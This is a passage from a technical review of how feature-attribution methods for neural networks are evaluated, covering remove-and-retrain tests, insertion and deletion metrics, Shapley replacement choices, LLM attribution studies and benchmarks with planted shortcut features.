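*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) introduced a different test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). A model might do badly on altered images simply because it has never seen any like them, so ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attributions found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

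In Hooker and colleagues' tests, the best-known gradient-based methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help, but SquareGrad and VarGrad did much better. Muzellec and colleagues later found the same advantage for these two methods on ResNet50 without retraining, so it does not depend on one kind of test. However, Hooker and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods and simple controls, so their results do not show whether perturbation-based or gradient-based methods are more faithful.

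ROAR also scores a different network from the one that the attributions explain. Suppose "awful" and "dreadful" always occur together in a set of reviews, and a model relies only on "awful". A faithful method would rank "awful" first. After ROAR removes that word from every review, the retrained model can learn from "dreadful" instead, and its accuracy does not fall, so the test gives a correct attribution a poor score. Photographs contain a lot of such redundancy. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 per cent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, and the retrained networks still reached about 64 per cent accuracy, compared with about 77 per cent on the intact images.

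The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If a method removes exactly the pixels that make up a dog, the blank area has the outline of a dog, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that outline. ROAR is a reasonable test of which pixels carry information about the label, but it is weak evidence about which pixels a particular trained model uses.

### The charge of circularity

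The deletion test repeats the operation that perturbation-based methods are built on. Muzellec and colleagues concede this in their conclusion, giving occlusion and deletion as an example. They point out that gradients come from training the model to classify.

Deletion tests do favour occlusion on the first removal. Occlusion ranks features by how far the output falls when each one is removed alone, so if the test uses the same baseline and the same patches, no method can beat occlusion's first choice. This guarantee doesn't extend to later removals, because occlusion never measures the effect of removing a second feature as well. In the film-review function, the occlusion order has a deletion score of 0.667, slightly worse than the average of 0.656 over all six possible orders.

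On real networks, too, a method's resemblance to the test does not explain the whole ranking. Of the methods tested on ResNet50, occlusion most closely resembles the deletion test, but it scored only 0.20 for insertion minus deletion, level with Gradient×Input. Resemblance may still help RISE, which averages the output over many partly blanked images and so measures something close to insertion.

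Gradient-based methods can benefit from circular tests too. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients passes automatically because it has this property, called completeness. KernelSHAP also passes automatically, while occlusion and the plain gradient usually fail.

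A test that resembles a method is a problem only if researchers treat the test as neutral. A user who wants to know how removing parts of a photograph affects a model's output should use a method and a test that both remove parts of photographs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, defining faithfulness only relative to a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance. An attribution must predict the effects of those changes, and the model's training must have included such changes. The paper criticises both families of methods under this definition. It argues that gradients describe much smaller changes than the ones people ask about, and that perturbation-based methods use baselines unlike the training data.

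### Reversals between measures on image models

RISE had the best insertion-minus-deletion score on ResNet50 (0.41) but the worst μFidelity (0.34). μFidelity is biased towards maps with fine detail. Random maps of scattered pixels scored 0.31, while random smooth blobs scored 0.14. Comparing each method with random maps of similar texture roughly corrects for this bias. RISE's smooth maps then score 0.20 above chance and the plain gradient, at 0.40, only 0.09 above it, so RISE beats the plain gradient on both measures. The correction is crude, because a RISE map is more complicated than a single blob, but it shows that an uncorrected μFidelity score can be misleading.

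The reversal is also specific to one network. Across the ten unfiltered methods in the comparison of queries and gradients, the scores that Muzellec and colleagues published give the following rank correlations between insertion minus deletion and μFidelity:

| Network | Rank correlation between the two measures |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.20 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.80 |
| ViT | 0.33 |

Excluding RISE raises the correlation on ResNet50 to 0.66, so this one method accounts for much of the disagreement there. On ViT, no single reversal in rank explains the low correlation. Sobol, for example, ties for the highest μFidelity but has the seventh-best insertion-minus-deletion score.

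### Disagreement among measures on tabular data

The workshop paper *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) tested the faithfulness metrics themselves. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of five datasets, one synthetic and four real, with 14 to 561 features before encoding. They explained the predictions with KernelSHAP, which only needs to query the model, and with Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which need access to the network. They ran each method with four baselines: the median of each feature, a sample of the training data, five examples of the opposite class, and the five nearest neighbours. They used random scores as a control.

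They then ranked the explanations by three measures:

- Prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds noise to the top $k$ features and records the average change in the prediction.
- The ablation score perturbs features in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of each set of explanations with the shapes of the others, and counts a set as better the closer it is to them.

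Barr and colleagues report little consensus between the resulting rankings, whichever of three correlation coefficients they used. However, in their list of the three best explanations for each neural network, PGI and the ablation score give the same three explanations in the same order on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differs. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that bottleneck distance does not assess faithfulness, since it only selects the explanation most like the rest, which will probably be a bad one if most of the explanations are bad.

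These top-three lists also bear on the charge of circularity. Both PGI and the ablation score perturb the input, but KernelSHAP has only 3 of the 15 top places under either measure, while Integrated Gradients has 7 and Deep SHAP has 5. KernelSHAP does best on German Credit, where it has the first two places, and has none on the dataset with 561 features. This fits the argument that query methods perform poorly when the input has many features, but with so few datasets the evidence is only suggestive.

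The choice of baseline had a more consistent effect than the choice of method. Explanations that used examples of the opposite class took 11 of the 15 places, and those that used training data took the other 4. Researchers who compare two methods with only one baseline each could easily mistake a difference between baselines for a difference between families.

On real data, the best baseline under PGI also depended on how many features PGI perturbed. For Integrated Gradients on Spambase, a spam-detection dataset with 57 features, the opposite-class baseline did best up to 11 features, the training-data baseline from 12 to 41, and the median baseline after that. With Gaussian noise and the study's usual $k$, PGI ranked random scores above explanations that used the median baseline. Replacing the noise with values drawn from the data changed the ranking.

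#### Why the measures disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such measures conflict because they test different claims, not because some are poor indicators of the same thing. On this account, faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so researchers can assess it only against a definite claim about the model. Insertion and deletion fit this account well. Insertion tests whether a few words are enough for a prediction, while deletion tests whether the prediction depends on them, and the correct answers can conflict.

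An experiment by Barr and colleagues shows that some measures are also poor indicators of faithfulness. They took the correct explanations of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between inputs, making the set less faithful at each step. Only the ablation score worsened at every step. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled more than half, and PGI did not fall steadily. An explanation taken from another input is wrong under any definition of faithfulness, so PGI's failure cannot be due to its measuring a different kind.

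### Language models

Two recent studies put both kinds of method through the same tests on large language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models with published weights. Most of their methods need derivatives or similar signals from inside the network. Two of them alter the input or the network and measure the effect:

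- ReAGent replaces words with alternatives suggested by a second language model. It needs only the output probabilities of the model it explains.
- Value Zeroing removes a word's contribution inside the network, so it is perturbation-based but needs more than query access.

In their deletion and insertion tests, Huang and Chan removed or added 5 per cent of the words at a time and measured how often the model's answer flipped. A high deletion score and a low insertion score are therefore good. The results for Llama include film reviews from IMDb and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage:

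| Method | IMDb deletion | IMDb insertion | BoolQ deletion | BoolQ insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ReAGent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Random scores | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

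Value Zeroing does better than every gradient-based method in the table on film reviews but worse than all of them on BoolQ. The same reversal occurs on Mistral. ReAGent, the only method here that works with query access alone, does no better than random scores. Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings because it is slow, so the result may reflect too few queries. Even with those settings, it took 17.5 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 0.63 seconds for the plain gradient.

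Huang and Chan state that Value Zeroing would in theory be the upper bound on both tests if they tracked the change in probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a word. This does not follow, because a method that measures each removal separately can still choose a poor order for removing words together, as the film-review function shows.

They prefer a softer test, in which each word stays in the input with a probability equal to its attribution. Earlier versions of this test had a serious flaw. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient kept 21 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores then outscored six established methods at preserving the model's output, simply because they preserved more of the text. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores $s_i$, which lie between 0 and 1, to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that all methods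 keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

No method leads consistently when the corrected test keeps the important words. When it removes them, Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average on both models. But for each model and dataset, they chose the number of network layers it uses based on performance on the same measures, which gave it a tuning advantage like FORGrad's.

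On one of the two models, the average also depends largely on one dataset, BoolQ. Its scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores for the other four datasets stay below 0.9. Value Zeroing ranks eighth out of nine when all five datasets are averaged, behind random scores. Without BoolQ, it ranks first, just ahead of the model's raw attention weights.

In the other study, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, asked Llama 3.1-8B 350 questions about short passages. They compared AttnLRP, a gradient-based method with special rules for attention, with AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one word at a time and records the effect. Like Value Zeroing, AtMan needs access inside the network. For their test, they hid up to 20 per cent of the words from the attention mechanism, starting with either the most or the least important. They then measured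 how much more the answer changed when the important words went first:

| Method | Difference in overlap with the original answer |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.323 |
| AtMan | 0.055 |
| Random scores | −0.006 |

AtMan and the test both alter attention, but AtMan lost by a wide margin. Lan and colleagues adapted its code to this model themselves, so a weak implementation could explain some of the gap. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a method wins whenever it resembles the test.

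The query methods' lead on ResNet50 does not carry over to these language models. The gradient-based methods clearly beat the one query method on insertion, and the methods that perturb the network's internals win or lose depending on the task. But these studies did not compare the same set of methods as the one on photographs. Neither includes LIME, KernelSHAP, plain occlusion, or any counterpart to RISE, Sobol or HSIC. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) develops a score that needs only the model's probabilities, but evaluates it on seven prompts and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is too little to rank the families. A closer test would run a random-masking method such as RISE on the words of a prompt, with several thousand queries, and compare it with the gradient-based methods on both IMDb and BoolQ.

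## Whether altered inputs can be trusted as evidence

Perturbation-based methods remove features from an input to produce attributions, as do deletion tests to check them. Something has to replace the removed features, and the replacement can also affect the output. For example, blacking out a dog's head in a photograph removes the head but also adds a black patch, which few training photographs contain. If the score for "dog" falls, either change could be the reason.

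### Six ways to remove a feature

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as ways of simulating a feature's removal. They differ in what they put in its place. The longer version of that work, *Explaining by Removing*, lists methods that use each of these replacements:

| Replacement | What it does to a photograph | Method that uses it |
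|---|---|---|
| Zero | leaves a black patch, if 0 codes for black | RISE |
| Mean or other default value | leaves a patch of one colour | LIME on images |
| Blur | smooths the patch | Meaningful Perturbations |
| Random draw from the data | inserts a patch from another photograph | KernelSHAP |
| Draw conditional on the other features | inserts a patch that fits the rest of the picture | PredDiff |
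| Generated infill | paints in new content | FIDO-CA |

Zero and the mean are quick to use as replacement values, but they can carry information. Zero missed payments is a good sign about a borrower, which is different from knowing nothing about their payments. The mean may also be a value that no one has. Suppose a model scores how abnormal a blood reading is with $f(x) = x^2$, and half of all patients have a reading of 1 and half have −1. For a patient at 1, replacing the reading with the mean lowers the output from 1 to 0, while replacing it with a random patient's reading always leaves the output at 1.

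Blurring part of an image keeps its colours and rough shapes, so some of the evidence remains. Replacing that part with a random draw gives realistic values, but they are chosen without regard to the rest of the image and can put a cat's head on a dog's body.

Conditional draws and generated infill avoid such mismatches, but they need a model of the data, which query access to the classifier does not provide. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this extra estimation as a disadvantage of the conditional approach. Both replacements can also restore the evidence that was removed. Given a photograph of a dog with its head removed, an infill program will probably paint in another dog's head. The classifier's score will then hardly fall, so the head will appear not to matter.

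### Two identical features

Suppose a dataset records the same temperature in two columns, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and a model reads only the first: $f(x) = x_1$. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is $(1,1)$. The Shapley value depends on the average output when only some of the features are known:

| Features known | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
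| Independent replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional replacement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Independent replacement draws $x_1$ from the data without regard to $x_2$, so the output averages 0. Conditional replacement draws $x_1$ only from cases where $x_2 = 1$, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them.

With independent replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 whenever it arrives and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are $(1, 0)$. With conditional replacement, whichever feature arrives first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the values are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

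Occlusion attributions change even more, from $(1, 0)$ with independent replacement to $(0, 0)$ with conditional replacement, because each feature determines the other.

This can also happen when the features are correlated but not identical. If they follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and correlation $\rho$, the conditional Shapley values are $(1-\rho/2,\; \rho/2)$. A correlation of 0.6 therefore gives the unused feature a score of 0.3.

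The plain gradient and the Integrated Gradients scores with a baseline of $(0,0)$ are both $(1, 0)$. In this example, a query method agrees with the gradient-based methods when it uses independent replacement, but not when it uses conditional replacement.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute over these two answers. Datta, Sen and Zick favour independent replacement, which gives credit only to features the model uses, as do two later papers discussed below. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, though their software approximated it with independent draws. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed better ways to estimate the conditional version.

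Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement with a causal argument. They distinguish a real object's features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two temperatures always match in the real world, but anyone can enter different numbers in the two columns. Only the first column affects the output, so only the first should get credit. On this view, the SHAP software's use of independent draws was correct, and replacing them with better conditional estimates is a mistake.

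They also ran experiments on linear models, in which conditional replacement produced much larger errors. However, they took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. Independent replacement gives exactly this score for any linear model, so they had already assumed that independent replacement was right.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how conditional attributions can mislead. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features. Conditional replacement gave non-zero scores to the other seven. In a fairness review, an analyst could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model uses a feature it ignores.

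They also found that conditional scores can be very sensitive to noise in the data. If each of a patient's ten measurements is unique in the training data, knowing any one of them leaves only the patient's own record as a match. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders of adding them gives every feature an equal score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Treating similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

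A feature's conditional score can fall when the feature increases, even if that increase raises the output. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $f = 100x + y$, where the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally likely. When $x$ is 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 lowers its conditional score from 16.1 to −7.9, because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional replacement on the grounds that it shows how a model depends on the information in each feature, whichever column the model takes it from. They trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had used LSD. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the original forest's conditional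 attributions. This agreement makes the attributions useful for studying the data, but also suggests that they describe what any accurate model could learn from a feature as much as what this model uses.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. In their loan example, they repeatedly set the feature with the highest score to its mean. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the independent scores to choose the features. This was bound to happen, because their model was linear in the log-odds of default, and an independent score is exactly the change that this replacement causes.

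In their second example, conditional replacement worked better. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than independent scores, because conditional replacement also assigned credit to correlated genes that the regression had left out.

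Chen and colleagues usually recommend independent replacement for explaining a model, which is a different task from discovering which genes matter. If faithfulness means matching what the model uses, $(1,0)$ is the faithful answer for the two temperatures. Conditional scores can still help detect indirect bias, where a model relies on a sensitive attribute through features correlated with it, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler analyses of correlation can find this too.

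*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option that accounts for how features affect one another in the real world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and the scores are $(0.5, 0.5)$. If a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. The user must know the causal structure, which is often harder to establish than the correlations.

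### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing features independently can create impossible inputs. Drawing a person's age and years of employment separately, for example, can produce a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem, because the model was not trained on such inputs and may respond erratically. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. An attribution for a real photograph of a dog could then largely reflect how the classifier handles black pixels.

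Frye and colleagues tested the problem on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 readings each. In 99 per cent of the points, all the readings were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five readings were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. An outlier detector learned to identify these points perfectly, and the correct explanation for each was that its first five readings did not match the rest.

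With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed to give the first five readings the highest scores even when the data had almost no noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. The independent draws had mixed readings near 0 with readings near 1, which created new outliers, so other readings received credit for a mismatch that the method had introduced. But Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distribution from the formula that generated the data, whereas users with real data have to estimate it.

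The detector does flag those mixtures, as a defender of independent replacement can correctly reply. A model's response to any input is a fact about the model, and the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between real objects and algorithm inputs supports this. But that response may have nothing to do with the prediction being explained. A lender's model may behave strangely for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience without this ever affecting a real applicant.

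Whether unnatural inputs are good evidence depends on the claim. Setting inputs to zero can show directly how a model would respond to a broken sensor that returns zeros. For claims about ordinary photographs, a single grey patch is weaker evidence, but a user can strengthen it by putting the same patch over an unimportant part of the background, and by repeating the test with a blur and with a patch from another picture. If the model's "dog" score falls only when the dog's head is covered, and falls with every replacement, the drop is unlikely to be a reaction to grey patches.

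*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* describes another check, proposed by Bluecher and colleagues in 2024, which measures how confident the model remains in the original class after occlusion. Unnatural patches tend to reduce this confidence. High confidence is ambiguous, though, because it could also mean that the replacement left the evidence in place, as when an infill program repaints a dog's head.

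Changing the model can also avoid the problem. *Explaining by Removing* lists methods that train the model with missing features, or train a separate model for each set of features. Inputs with missing features then resemble the training data. But a separately trained model gives only indirect evidence about the original, as in remove-and-retrain tests.

### Whether gradients avoid the problem

The plain gradient uses only the original input, but other gradient-based methods also run the network on unnatural inputs. SmoothGrad adds noise to every pixel. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these more realistic than the mixtures of black and original pixels that Shapley values require. They may be right, but a network will not necessarily respond more normally to a picture that looks more natural to a person.

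Even the plain gradient depends on behaviour that the training data did not determine. If the two temperature columns are always equal, the data cannot distinguish between these three models, because all of them return the temperature:

| Model | Plain gradient | Shapley value, independent | Shapley value, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
| $x_2$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
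| $2x_1 - x_2$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

Training requires the two derivatives to sum to 1 but doesn't determine each one, because the two temperatures always change together in the data. The gradient of $2x_1 - x_2$ correctly describes how the output would change if the second temperature rose alone, but this behaviour never affects a prediction on ordinary data.

The problem remains even when every input is natural. The Integrated Gradients path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes only through points where the two temperatures are equal, yet the scores for the third model are $(2, -1)$. This is because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one temperature while holding the other fixed, which makes them unequal.

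Frye and colleagues give the general version of this argument. If $d$ hidden factors determine $n$ features almost exactly, an input can change in only $d$ independent directions and still resemble the data. The data do not constrain the model's gradient in the other $n - d$ directions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a large part of the gradient may describe changes that would not occur between real photographs.

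A user can remove the unconstrained part of the gradient by keeping only the component that lies along the data. The two temperatures vary along the direction $(1,1)$, so all three gradients become $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same as the conditional Shapley values. Like conditional replacement, this requires knowledge of the data, and it hides whether a model uses one column or the other.

Where the data do not constrain a model, the training method can still favour one of the models that fit equally well. Chen and colleagues repeated their gene experiment with Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty spreads weight across correlated features. Independent scores then identified more of the 40 genes than they had with Lasso. Estimating the conditional scores for the Lasso model had taken six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. The attributions changed because the model had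 changed, and they were faithful to the model in both cases.

Perturbation-based and gradient-based methods therefore both depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Developers can also build models that make either kind of attribution misleading. Sarpong and Commey include this risk among the common failures of attribution.

### Replacement choices in flood detection

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* measures how much the replacement matters for one trained network, a U-Net that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. The researchers trained and tested it on about 450 images from 11 floods. They covered one patch at a time and recorded how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the flooded area.

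They varied the shape of the patches and what replaced them. The patches were about 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, and were overlapping squares, separate squares or superpixels. There were five replacements:

- the lowest value in the image channel
- the average value of the background
- a constant drawn from the values around the patch
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order

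In images dominated by wide rivers, when patches were replaced with the background average, water patches supported the prediction of water and background patches interfered with it. Replacing patches with shuffled pixels reversed both effects. The researchers had grouped the images partly by their scores under the background average, so the consistent result for that replacement is partly due to selection. Selection does not explain why shuffling reversed the result.

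The lowest value produced a third pattern, with mostly positive scores everywhere and higher ones for the background. Water looks dark on radar, so replacing background pixels with a very low value adds a false sign of water as well as removing what was there. The constants drawn from nearby pixels and the patches from other images gave results similar to the background average, probably because most of the pixels they came from were background.

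Patch size mattered too. A 128-pixel square covers a sixteenth of the image, so it changed the prediction more than a small patch did, but it could not distinguish a narrow river from its banks. Covering the image with non-overlapping 8-pixel squares gives more detail but takes 4,096 queries instead of 16.

The researchers checked the attributions with a deletion test on 44 images. The average overlap between predicted and actual water during deletion ranged from about 0.3 to above 0.7, depending on the replacement and the type of image. No replacement was consistently the most faithful. The test had the same problem as the methods it was meant to check. When the researchers first replaced regions with random noise, the network labelled them as water whatever they had contained, so the researchers switched to the average value of the opposite class.

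These results are hard to compare with the disagreement between perturbation-based and gradient-based methods because the benchmark covers one network and one dataset, includes no gradient-based method, and reports neither rank correlations nor the overlap of the top features. The closest comparison is the sign agreement used by Krishna and colleagues. For the wide rivers, it would probably be close to zero, its minimum, between the background average and shuffled pixels. Changing the replacement within one query method can therefore reverse an explanation completely, but the benchmark does not show whether this happens more often than a reversal between the two families of methods.

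Barr and colleagues found that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method on tabular data, and other studies suggest that this is true of other settings too. According to the flood benchmark's review of earlier work, Pihlgren and Främling found in 2025 that how a perturbation-based method divides an image and samples its masks can affect the explanation more than the rule that turns the outputs into scores.

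## Tests on models whose relevant features are known

The deletion test on flood images could not show which attributions were right, because nobody knew which pixels the network relied on. Other researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance which features matter. Some choose what determines the label in the training data, and others build a network in which certain inputs cannot reach the output. They then check whether an attribution method ranks the relevant inputs first. This check need not resemble any attribution method, whereas a deletion test alters inputs much as perturbation-based methods do.

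However, a model may not follow the planted rule. If a researcher adds a watermark to every training photograph of a boat, the network may still recognise boats by the water around them. A map that highlights the water would then score poorly even though it is faithful to the model. Researchers address this problem by testing whether the trained model follows the rule, by setting the network's structure or weights by hand, or by measuring what the trained model responds to.

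### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted made-up words in two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single word that gives away the label
- a word that gives away the label only if another special word is also present
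- a pair of words whose order determines the label

They enlarged each real dataset by 20 per cent with examples containing shortcuts, then trained an LSTM and the transformer BERT. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, they tested them on texts whose labels followed the planted rule. These models all scored at least 99.7 per cent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance, so the information must have come from the planted words.

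Precision is the share of a method's top one or two words that are planted words. The table gives averages over the three datasets, using each method's best published settings:

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
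| Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the three shortcuts, a gradient-based method comes first on both networks, Integrated Gradients on the LSTM and the plain gradient on BERT. The plain gradient comes last on the LSTM. LIME, the only query method, comes second on both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because it has residual connections, which let signals skip layers.

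Settings matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT, combining a word's many derivatives into a single score by taking the length of their vector gives an average precision of 0.98, but taking their mean gives 0.42, because positive and negative derivatives cancel. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from zeros to BERT's mask token raises average precision from 0.44 to 0.65. LIME improves from 0.68 to 0.83 when it uses 3,000 altered texts instead of 100. Developers looking for an unknown shortcut can't choose settings by comparing results like these, because they have no planted answer to check against.

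The accuracy check is also weaker for the two-word shortcuts. Every test text in the ordered-pair experiment contains both words, so a model that processes text from left to right could get every label right by using only the word that comes first. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by inserting one of the two words alone into some of the real training texts without changing the label. But the accuracy check would not detect a model that still used only the first word, and a method that highlighted only that word would get a precision of 0.5 despite being correct about the model.

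### Planted effects in simulated tables

Koenen and Wright planted numerical effects instead of words. They simulated outcomes by adding up separate effects and some random noise:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p\,g(X_p) + \varepsilon$$

The function $g$ was a straight line, a line with bends or a function with jumps, and some simulations used categorical features instead of numerical ones. Because the effects add up, the true contribution of feature $j$ is $\beta_j\,g(x_j)$. For each setting, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks on tables with 12 features. They correlated each feature's scores with its true contributions across 1,000 test cases. SHAP, which they added for one set of simulations, was the only method that needed nothing beyond queries to the network.

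SHAP and the Shapley-based methods with access to the network recovered the contributions well, as did Integrated Gradients with each feature's mean as the baseline. Gradient×Input recovered linear effects but only partly recovered non-linear ones. For continuous features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations around zero with the contributions. Their scores can still be correct, because the derivative of a linear effect is $\beta_j$ in every case while the contribution $\beta_j x_j$ varies, so the two should not be expected to correlate.

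In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each method had to rank those ten above the rest, which a derivative can do. The plain gradient ranked them almost perfectly for linear effects and categories, even with little training data. Integrated Gradients with the mean as baseline did noticeably worse, although it had recovered the contributions well. It gives an important feature a score close to zero for anyone whose value for that feature is average, so an irrelevant feature can outrank it.

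The Shapley-based methods with access to the network also separated relevant from irrelevant features better than SHAP did. Koenen and Wright ran SHAP with 50 samples, so sampling error may explain part of this difference.

Preprocessing changed the results for methods that compare each feature with zero. The simulated features had means between −2 and 2, so zero was often an unusual value. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes zero the average, most methods agreed. Leaving the data unscaled, or dividing by the largest absolute value, made the zero-baseline methods worse, especially for non-linear effects. Using the mean as the baseline fixed this. Coding categories as 1, 2, 3 and so on also worsened the results, because it imposes an order that the categories do not have. Giving each category its own column of zeros and ones worked better.

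To check what the networks had learned, Koenen and Wright compared them with linear regression. With standardised features of equal strength, the networks explained 75 per cent of the variance for effects with bends and 60 per cent for effects with jumps, against 47 and 23 per cent for the regression. The networks had clearly learned some of the non-linearity, but these figures do not show how close they came to the best possible fit. Some mismatches between attribution scores and true contributions could therefore be due to errors in the networks rather than in the attribution method.

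Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their design makes this conclusion likely because the planted effects do not interact, leaving the baseline as the main source of disagreement. The simulations therefore cannot show which family of methods handles interactions better.

### Networks with disconnected inputs

With photographs, researchers can control the network as well as the data. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arranged photographs in two-by-two grids and asked each method to explain the score for one photograph's class. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on that photograph:

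$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

$A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, and $x_i$ is the photograph in question. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

In the standard version of this test, the network processes the whole grid at once, so every photograph can affect every class score. In one grid with two species of dog, features of one dog influenced the score for the other. A method that highlighted both dogs could therefore lose points on this test even if it was faithful to the network.

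Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, which passes each photograph through the network separately and gives it its own classifier, so the other three photographs cannot influence its score, whatever the network learned in training. Two opposite corners contain the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not it affected the score.

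Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect on this test, because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. Each family also had a method that failed:

- Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a late layer by their average gradients. It highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because the averaging discards the location of the gradients.
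- RISE gave noisy maps for about half of the grids. Irrelevant pixels share masks with relevant ones and receive credit from them.

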